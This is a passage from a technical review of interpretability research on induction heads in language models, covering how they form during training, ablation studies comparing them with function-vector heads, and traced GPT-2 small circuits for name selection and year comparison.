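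Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples for Pythia-14M and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% by the end of the training interval. The model with 160 million parameters gained 9.8% with patterns from Pythia-14M's samples, compared with 2.6% with patterns from its own.

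The interventions also moved the loss-based in-context learning score in the same direction as the induction scores. Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden common causes are possible. Repetitive text could also train other mechanisms that use repetition, so the evidence is weaker than if only the heads had changed.

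### Evenly spread samples and a sudden rise

Chen and colleagues divided training into intervals of 100 updates and found that influential samples were about equally common throughout, with similar scores. If a burst of repetitive text had triggered the sudden rise in induction scores, influential samples should have clustered just before the rise.

They then tested whether it matters when a sample appeared in training. In Pythia-14M, they replaced the influential samples from updates 1,400–1,500, while the heads were forming, with influential samples from updates 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 or 1,900–2,000. All three replacements worked better than random samples, by more than three standard errors. In another run, they masked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in this window, so the model learned from only about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each batch. The induction score still rose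 noticeably.

Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads develop through "steady accumulation". In their account, the heads form once the model has processed enough tokens, and influential samples only reduce how many tokens it needs.

The masking experiment makes it unlikely that formation depends on a few special samples in the window. But the model had already trained on about 2.9 billion tokens by update 1,400, so the experiment doesn't show that 5% of the data would have been enough from the beginning.

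A fixed token threshold is also hard to reconcile with the batch-size experiments. With a context of 1,024 tokens, formation started after about 53 million tokens when the batch size was 16, and after about 426 million when it was 512. In Aoyama and colleagues' equation, formation starts at a roughly constant value of $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$, where $U$ is the number of updates, $B$ the batch size and $C$ the context length. Doubling the number of updates therefore increases this product more than doubling the batch size or the context length does.

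The same sample may affect a model differently at different points in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that a sample's influence should peak or change sign when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. They demonstrated this in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. Training on "dog" first helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals, but later hurt when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. In language models, they also found sudden changes in the influence of tokens that complete a repeated pair. The samples that Chen and colleagues identified may therefore be equally common throughout training but matter most while the circuit is forming.

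### Reweighting the data on purpose

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change in a model's internal structure and calculate which change in the training data should produce it. They call this patterning. Let $d\mu$ be a small change in a list of measurements, one for each head, of how much the loss rises when that head's weights vary around their trained values. Let $dh$ be a small change in how much each training token counts. For small changes,

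$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where each entry of the matrix $\chi$, called a susceptibility, relates one head to one token. Inverting this relationship gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the heads:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu.$$

Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for non-square matrices. The matrix can be broken down into pairs, each made up of a pattern in the data and the pattern across the heads that responds to it. In a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, the second-strongest pair linked repeated token sequences to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet could therefore change the weights of the tokens in that data pattern to strengthen or weaken the circuit.

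They multiplied the loss on tokens that were strongly part of the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting. Tokens outside the pattern kept a weight of 1, and tokens partly in it received intermediate weights.

- With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- With a weight of 1, which is ordinary training, most models formed one induction head and some formed two.
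- With a weight of 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 4 often had three of them.

Previous-token heads changed in much the same way. The intervention was not perfectly selective, because a weight of 0 also affected how the heads responded to word fragments, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The susceptibilities take a lot of compute to calculate, and a simpler selection of tokens can also suppress the circuit. Şahin and colleagues did this by leaving repeated token pairs out of the loss. The theory also applies strictly only to very small changes in the data, and a weight of 0 or 4 is a large change. The effect on induction heads was still in the predicted direction.

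### How many induction heads a model has

The companion paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) counted the induction heads in several open models. A head qualified if its attention to the right token was at least 50 times the baseline. To check that these heads matter, Xu ablated them together and tested whether the model could still complete a pair of random tokens that had occurred once before in a sequence of 256. This test is hard even for intact models.

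| Model | Attention heads | Induction heads | Accuracy of intact model | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% |

A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters had between three and six induction heads, depending on the threshold used to count them. The number of induction heads didn't grow steadily with model size or with the total number of heads.

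Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce accuracy in Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B. In OLMoE, it reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, so much of the effect there may not be specific to the four heads. Ablating the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads also nearly eliminated the ability in all three larger models, as the two-step account of the circuit predicts.

In Pythia 1B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 times the baseline raises the number of induction heads from 3 to 11, and ablating all 11 removes the little accuracy that was left. Crosbie and Shutova's threshold gives about 30 in Llama-3-8B, but they used a different score, so the counts are not directly comparable.

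### Heads that stop doing induction

Which heads act as induction heads can change during pretraining even when their number is stable. Xu screened every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE (a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token) at up to ten checkpoints per model. In each model, of the heads that qualified as induction heads at either the first checkpoint that had any or the final checkpoint, only about a third qualified at both.

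At OLMoE's first public checkpoint, its two strongest induction heads scored 165 and 156 times the baseline. By the end of training, they had fallen to 3 and 1 times the baseline, while another head had risen from 25 to 165. In OLMo 1B, some heads became induction heads later in training, but none stopped being induction heads.

A head that no longer attends like an induction head may still contribute to induction. Xu ablated the former induction heads at the final checkpoint and found that the effect depended on what kind of head they had become. In Pythia 1B, three of them had come to attend mainly to the first token of the text. Ablating these three reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but no longer did so at the final checkpoint.

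OLMoE's two strongest early heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A in A B ... A to the first A instead of to B. Ablating the one that had fallen from 156 to 1 still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, out of less than 5. Ablating a third head, which had come to attend to the first token, had almost no effect.

Xu concludes that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is itself a step in induction. This is closer to the "pointer arithmetic" that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2 than to the standard circuit. The ablations show that a screen for induction attention can miss heads that induction depends on, but they don't show which mechanism OLMoE uses.

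The evidence is also limited because each model is a single training run, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. OLMoE's heads may also have changed before the first public checkpoint. The models got worse at the test as training went on. Ablating a few heads early in training lowered the accuracy of Pythia 1B and OLMoE by more than 10 percentage points, so both must have answered more than 10% of cases correctly then, compared with 4–5% at the end.

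A model can also keep the same induction heads when its training data changes. Xu found the same five induction heads before and after developers switched the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from one collection of web text to another. But the model had already finished most of its training, the second stage was short, and both collections consisted of English web pages.

### Whether the findings fit together

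A steady supply of similar, useful samples can have little visible effect at first and then a large, sudden one, because the parts of the circuit depend on one another, as in the toy models. "Steady accumulation" describes this process reasonably well if it means gradual changes in the weights, not a fixed number of tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on natural text with different amounts of repetition, keeping batch size and context size fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster and further, but did not detectably change when the rise began. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that more repetitive data made induction heads develop sooner, as did Wang and Murfet. The results are compatible if the rise begins at about the same time but is steeper, because the score then reaches any given level earlier.

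The turnover of heads also makes sense, because training rewards the right prediction regardless of which heads produce it. If several heads do the same work, as in Singh and colleagues' small model, one of them may be able to change function without increasing the loss much. Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times with different random seeds, and each resulting model used a different set of heads to retrieve a code word from the prompt.

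This explanation of turnover is plausible but untested. The retraining experiments with influential samples used models with at most 160 million parameters, while Xu observed turnover long after the initial rise, in models with about a billion active parameters. Repeating a billion-parameter run with several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints would show whether the same kinds of heads tend to drop out and whether other heads take over first.

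## Removing induction heads to see whether few-shot learning fails

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, and ablated heads only in small models. To test whether induction heads also explain few-shot learning, researchers give a larger model solved examples, ablate its induction heads and count how many new cases it still gets right. Two groups reached opposite conclusions. In 2024, Crosbie and Shutova called induction heads a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning. A year later, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task shown in the examples.

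### Ablating the strongest induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova studied Llama-3-8B and the open model InternLM2-20B. They ablated the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, then the top 3%. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this meant ablating about 10 heads and then about 31. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over a large sample of English text.

They designed several tasks in which knowledge from training would help little. In three of them, the model had to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if it was random. The patterns were repetition (X H X H), recursion (V D D D) and center-embedding (X B V B X). In other tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words. A fruit and an animal might be "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession "Bar". If the new case was "mango shark", the examples could not include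 "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories rather than words. Without examples, both models scored close to chance.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent, with 20 examples for the four-label task and ten for the others.

| Task | Intact | 1% induction heads ablated | 1% random heads ablated | 3% induction heads ablated | 3% random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
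| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Center-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

Ablating about ten induction heads lowered the model's accuracy by up to 31.6 percentage points, while ablating as many random heads from the same layers lowered it by at most 5.8. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less on the letter tasks. On repetition, it fell from 88.1% to 73.4% with 1% of heads ablated and hardly fell further with 3%. On the four-label word pairs, ablating 3% of heads lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 41.3%.

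Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering yes-or-no questions. Ablating 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of this benefit when the task was judging whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task it removed 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between ablating induction heads and ablating random ones.

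On the pattern tasks, they also tried leaving the heads in place and only blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced performance about as much as ablating 1% of the heads, and somewhat less than ablating 3%. In InternLM2-20B, it usually reduced performance more than ablation did. This may be because a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and may write something misleading, whereas an ablated head writes only its average output.

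### How to extract a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found function-vector heads by a different route. They looked for heads that could restore a task after they had made the examples useless. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that show a task $t$ correctly, such as words with their antonyms. Average the output of each head $h$ at the last token to get $\bar{a}_h^t$.
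2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might come with "small", and record the probability of the right answer for a new word.
3. Repeat the shuffled run with one head's output replaced by $\bar{a}_h^t$, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The average rise over many prompts and tasks is the head's function-vector score.
4. Add up the averages of the set $A$ of highest-scoring heads:

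$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^t.$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. For GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, Todd and colleagues summed over 10 of the 448 heads. They gave the model a single word without examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only cases that the model could solve with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

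The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a vector in the late layers has much less effect. This suggests that the vector specifies the task and that later layers compute the answer.

Function vectors are usually averages over many prompts, but *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes them for single prompts to trace how each example contributes. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors work mainly at the colon before an answer and did not yet get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples.

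In a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much like induction heads. This makes the blocking experiment by Crosbie and Shutova, which stopped heads from attending to earlier labels, harder to interpret. If some of the blocked heads were also function-vector heads, the experiment would have stopped those from attending to the labels too.

### Ablating each kind without the other

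Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 2 7B. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since the typical function-vector head ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the top 10% of induction heads therefore also removes many function-vector heads.

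To separate induction heads from function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each type while leaving the top 2% of the other intact. They ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. None of these tasks had contributed to the function-vector scores.

Without this precaution, ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, in line with Crosbie and Shutova. With it, ablating induction heads in models above one billion parameters had about the same effect as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model both kinds mattered about equally.

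The loss-based score, by contrast, fell more from ablating induction heads than from ablating function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, although this difference shrank in larger models.

This evidence is not enough to dismiss induction heads, for two reasons. First, the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Ranking heads by the function-vector score is therefore likely to find more that matter for few-shot tasks, even new ones. Second, the overlap is a weaker explanation for Crosbie and Shutova's 1% ablation. A head at the 95th percentile for induction would not be among the top 1%, so the overlap could explain their result only if it came from the few heads that rank very high on both scores.

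### The same test in newly trained models

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations, excluding the overlap, in three models based on a three-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. Another began training with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers in the middle. The third applied a block of eight layers twice in each run. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

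In every model, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more harm to the loss-based score. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads were copies or descendants of two heads from the original four layers. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore seems to vary with how it was built, not only with its size.

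Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in a text. Beyond the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, which largely cancels out in the loss-based score. The damage from ablating induction heads grew along the text, so it is clearly visible in the score. In the ordinary model, ablating function-vector heads did more damage than ablating induction heads even at late tokens, which would not have been clear from the loss-based score alone.

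### Heads that work against the right answer

Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum was greater than 7. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some supported the right answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers").

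In Pythia-410M, on one family of rules, ablating the writers lowered the logit difference by 0.25 and ablating the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Ablating both left it almost unchanged, so someone who tested only the whole group would have concluded that these heads did nothing. Across all models and rules, ablating the cancellers alone improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

The labels are task-specific, since one group of cancellers supported the right answer on an antonym task. Wang did not study induction heads as a group, but the result is a reason for caution about Yin and Steinhardt's finding that ablating induction heads does no more damage than ablating random heads. Helpful and harmful heads could offset each other there too.

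### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 updates (2 billion tokens). Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 updates (34 billion tokens), and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. This is another way a head can drop out of a count of induction heads while remaining useful.

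Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model develop function-vector heads. A head that already finds relevant earlier tokens could learn to extract a task from them, and the model would then have less use for literal copying. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall because they attend to a wider range of tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy.

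Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector scores rose. Something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the early gains, and induction heads are a plausible candidate. With only eight checkpoints, though, it is hard to tell whether the induction heads or the accuracy gains came first.

### Copying words and copying tokens

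To find the heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed the word after a series of random tokens, then repeated the series, stopping just before the word. In an activation-patching test, they copied a head's output at that point into a run where the word had not appeared before. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head carried information about more than the next token.

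In four models with about seven or eight billion parameters, these concept heads overlapped little with the heads that copy single tokens. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane", by which point the model has processed the whole word.

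Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which contained their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They tested performance on these tasks by measuring accuracy on the next word, rather than how much the loss fell. In Llama 2 7B, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but not on exact copies. Ablating token heads impaired only the copying of nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because it could use the route through the other type of head. The effect of ablating token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and the two routes were less distinct for single-token words.

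Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different effects in translation. Feucht and colleagues took a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and copied the output of its concept heads into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then output the Chinese word for "child". When they copied the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model still translated the original word, but into a different language. The division is not complete, because in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

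Translation from examples therefore needs a head that conveys the task and a head that retrieves the word. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads by their attention on random tokens, so if concept heads count as induction heads, induction plays a larger part in few-shot learning than their ablations suggest.

### Weakening copying during training

Şahin and colleagues tested whether a model needs induction heads to develop few-shot learning by training with a loss that excluded tokens predictable by copying. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

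Removing the reward for copying worked better than suppressing the heads directly, which they had tried first. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy from a neighboring position instead. When they reset the weights of every head that started to match prefixes, a 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

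The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on few-shot tasks whose answer is in the question. At one billion parameters, its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 32.6% and 72.3%. Results were mixed on tasks that normally require an answer from outside the question. The table shows average accuracy in percent with five examples.

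| Kind of task | Example | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters | Capitalize a word | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.1 | 30.0 |
| Word forms and meanings | Past tense | 30.3 | 39.8 | 36.1 | 41.8 |
| Knowledge | Capital of a country | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
| Translation | French to English | 4.3 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Classifying passages | Sentiment | 39.2 | 9.4 | 41.2 | 23.2 |
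| All 34 tasks | | 20.6 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 25.2 |

On most tasks, both models were more accurate with five examples than with one, so they learned something from the examples. Function-vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Function-vector heads can therefore form without a full set of strong induction heads, although the weak induction that remained may have helped.

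The large losses are in classification, where the right label usually appears among the examples. On the sentiment task, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4% at one billion parameters. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the HAPAX model must often have written something other than either label.

When the right answer was excluded from the examples, the HAPAX model's advantage was larger at 2.8 billion parameters, where it averaged 30.3% against 18.4%. This comparison is misleading for tasks with only two labels, because all five examples then have the same label and the right answer is always the other one. A model that follows the examples will therefore fail. Past tenses and translations are a fairer test, because the answer rarely appears in the examples anyway. On translation, the HAPAX models were ahead by 1.8 percentage points at one billion parameters and by 3.7 at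 2.8 billion. On past tenses, they were ahead by 22.9 and 3.4 points, although the 3.4-point difference was not statistically significant.

A stricter version of the method also left out tokens that only resembled a repeated pair, which excluded 52.5% of the training tokens. The one-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 10.9%, although translation improved to 7.9%. This could mean that few-shot learning needs a looser form of copying. But the stricter rule also removed much other training signal, and the control run, which excluded tokens at random, was matched only to the milder version.

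### What the examples have to supply

Crosbie and Shutova disagree less with Yin and Steinhardt once we consider what the model has to take from the prompt. Nothing in training connects "mango shark" with "Foo", so the model has to retrieve the label from the examples. When the task is to name a country's capital, the examples only have to identify the task, because the model learned in training that the capital of Egypt is Cairo. Induction heads are well suited to retrieving labels, and function-vector heads to identifying a familiar task.

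The HAPAX results fit this division, since the model trained with less incentive to copy performed worst on tasks that required repeating something from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova's evidence is in one respect stronger than the HAPAX sentiment result, because they compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels. The ablated models could not fail by writing something else, so the drop to chance on the letter tasks means that they could no longer identify the right label.

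A few heads with both functions may still have caused that drop. Yin and Steinhardt did not study Llama-3-8B or the letter tasks. Repeating those tasks in that model, with its function-vector heads left intact, would show whether induction heads are needed for arbitrary labels or only appear to be because the two sets of heads overlap.

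## Two circuits traced in GPT-2 small: choosing a name and comparing years

An induction head is often only one step in a longer computation. Researchers have traced two such computations in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. One picks the right name in the IOI task, and the other picks a plausible end year for a war. Researchers identified the individual heads and MLPs involved, so it is possible to check whether a compressed model still contains them.

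### Following one sentence through 26 heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 100,000 of them, built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit roughly follows a simple rule: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

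To find it, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching, taking the replacement signals from sentences with three unrelated names. They first looked for the heads that directly change the logit difference, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. They found 26 of the 144 heads this way. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Kind of head | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
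|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

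At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads match the current "John" with the record at "went" and attend there. Both the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads output the position of the first "John".

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") fetch this information from the second "John" and add it to the queries of the name movers, which steers them away from "John". The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV circuits of the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

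The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues later found that one of them, head 10.7, suppresses "love" as a prediction for the next word after "All's fair in love and".

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail at the task when they ablated all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labeled the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, although only four behave much like name movers in the intact model. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model and so favors redundancy.

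The account leaves out the MLPs. The model still performed well when any single MLP except the first was removed, but it could not do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed together.

### Induction heads as pointers

An induction head at the second "John" would normally make "went" more likely as the next word, which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John four words later. But in finding "went", the head also picks up information about where the first "John" is, and the rest of the circuit uses that information.

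Wang and colleagues distinguished this position signal from a token signal, which identifies the repeated name itself. They ran the model on altered sentences and copied the output of the S-inhibition heads into the original run. To reverse only the position signal, for example, they swapped the first two names, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary went". The copied output then marked the position of "Mary" in the original sentence, and the name movers attended less to "Mary", the right answer.

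Let $p$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. Let $t$ be 1 for the original token signal, 0 for that of a random name and −1 for that of the other name. The resulting logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

When the position signal is reversed and the token signal is unchanged, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The model then assigns "John" a higher probability than the other name, so position matters more than identity. Adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their absolute positions.

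The duplicate-token and induction heads produce this signal. Altering the position information in their output did at least 88% as much damage as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues did not work out how an induction head writes a position, but they identified what its attention depends on. The keys at "went" come from the two previous-token heads, as in the standard circuit. The team found no significant effect through the queries, so these heads do not seem to use the "pointer arithmetic" that Olsson and colleagues reported for some GPT-2 heads to find "went".

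### Faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because they all repeat one. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave noisy results. With mean ablation, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

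This figure depends on the method. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit with their output on one particular three-name sentence, instead of their average output. The logit difference then fell by 1.44, about three times as much. They also kept the 26 heads intact at every token position, which should have made the circuit look better, whereas Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the positions where it has a role.

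High faithfulness can also hide missing parts. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for a logit difference of 3. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit $C$ complete only if it continues to behave like the model $M$ whichever of its heads are removed. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

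$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $\setminus$ means "without".

The IOI circuit passed this test for random sets and for whole classes of heads. It failed when a search chose the heads one at a time to maximize the gap, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could explain them.

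A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was even closer to the full model, within 0.1, but it was clearly less complete when whole classes of heads were removed. Selecting for faithfulness alone would have favored this simpler circuit. The last test, minimality, is whether every head is needed. Each of the 26 heads contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference once some suitable set of other heads was removed, which is a lenient standard.

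If this account is right and the model avoids "John" because the name is repeated, repeating "Mary" too should make it choose the wrong name more often. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an additional "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have come up with this example without knowing the circuit.

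### From 1732 to a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested the same model on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model has to complete the end year with a two-digit token above 32. They scored the model by taking the total probability of the tokens above the start year and subtracting the total for the rest. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts, and its top prediction was always valid.

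Hanna and colleagues used path patching, with replacement signals taken from the same sentence with 1701 as the start year. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of years after 01, including impossible dates. They found a two-stage circuit.

1. At the final "17", seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream. At this point, the token they promote most is "32" itself.
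2. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn this into a preference for later years. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years above 32. MLP 11 raises mostly the first 50 or so, which fits the usual length of a war. MLP 8 contributes mainly through the MLPs after it.

Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the main induction heads of the IOI circuit. This makes sense because the prompt has the form A B ... A. "17" occurs earlier, followed by "32", so an induction head would attend to "32" and copy it. The first stage therefore looks a lot like induction, with the MLPs correcting the copied answer.

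Hanna and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and their method was unlikely to reveal the previous-token heads it requires. The sentence with 1701 also has "17" before the last two digits of the start year. A head that records this "17" produces nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing.

Neurons in the MLPs can compare years when their outputs are added together, though no single neuron does so alone. Each neuron promotes or suppresses a fixed pattern of years, and the input determines only how strongly. Suppose one neuron suppresses all years up to 30 and is active when the start year is 30 or later, while another suppresses 31 to 50 and is active from 50 onward. For a start year of 60, both are active, so all years up to 50 become less likely. More neurons with different limits would make the cutoff more exact. In MLP 10, the ten most important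 of the 3,072 neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than.

When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the normal value, so the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task. When the inputs were swapped, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model fails without the circuit.

The year-comparison circuit also works on other prompts, such as a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". But given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model relies on other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorized answers and a general understanding of numbers.

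### Heads that count

A third kind of mechanism needs only one head. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) describe heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". The OV circuit of a successor head raises the logit of the next item in the order, whereas an induction head's raises the logit of the attended token itself. Successor heads help predict the next number in a numbered list.

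To find them, Gould and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a token $t$:

$$\text{MLP}_0(e_t)\;W_{OV}\;W_U.$$

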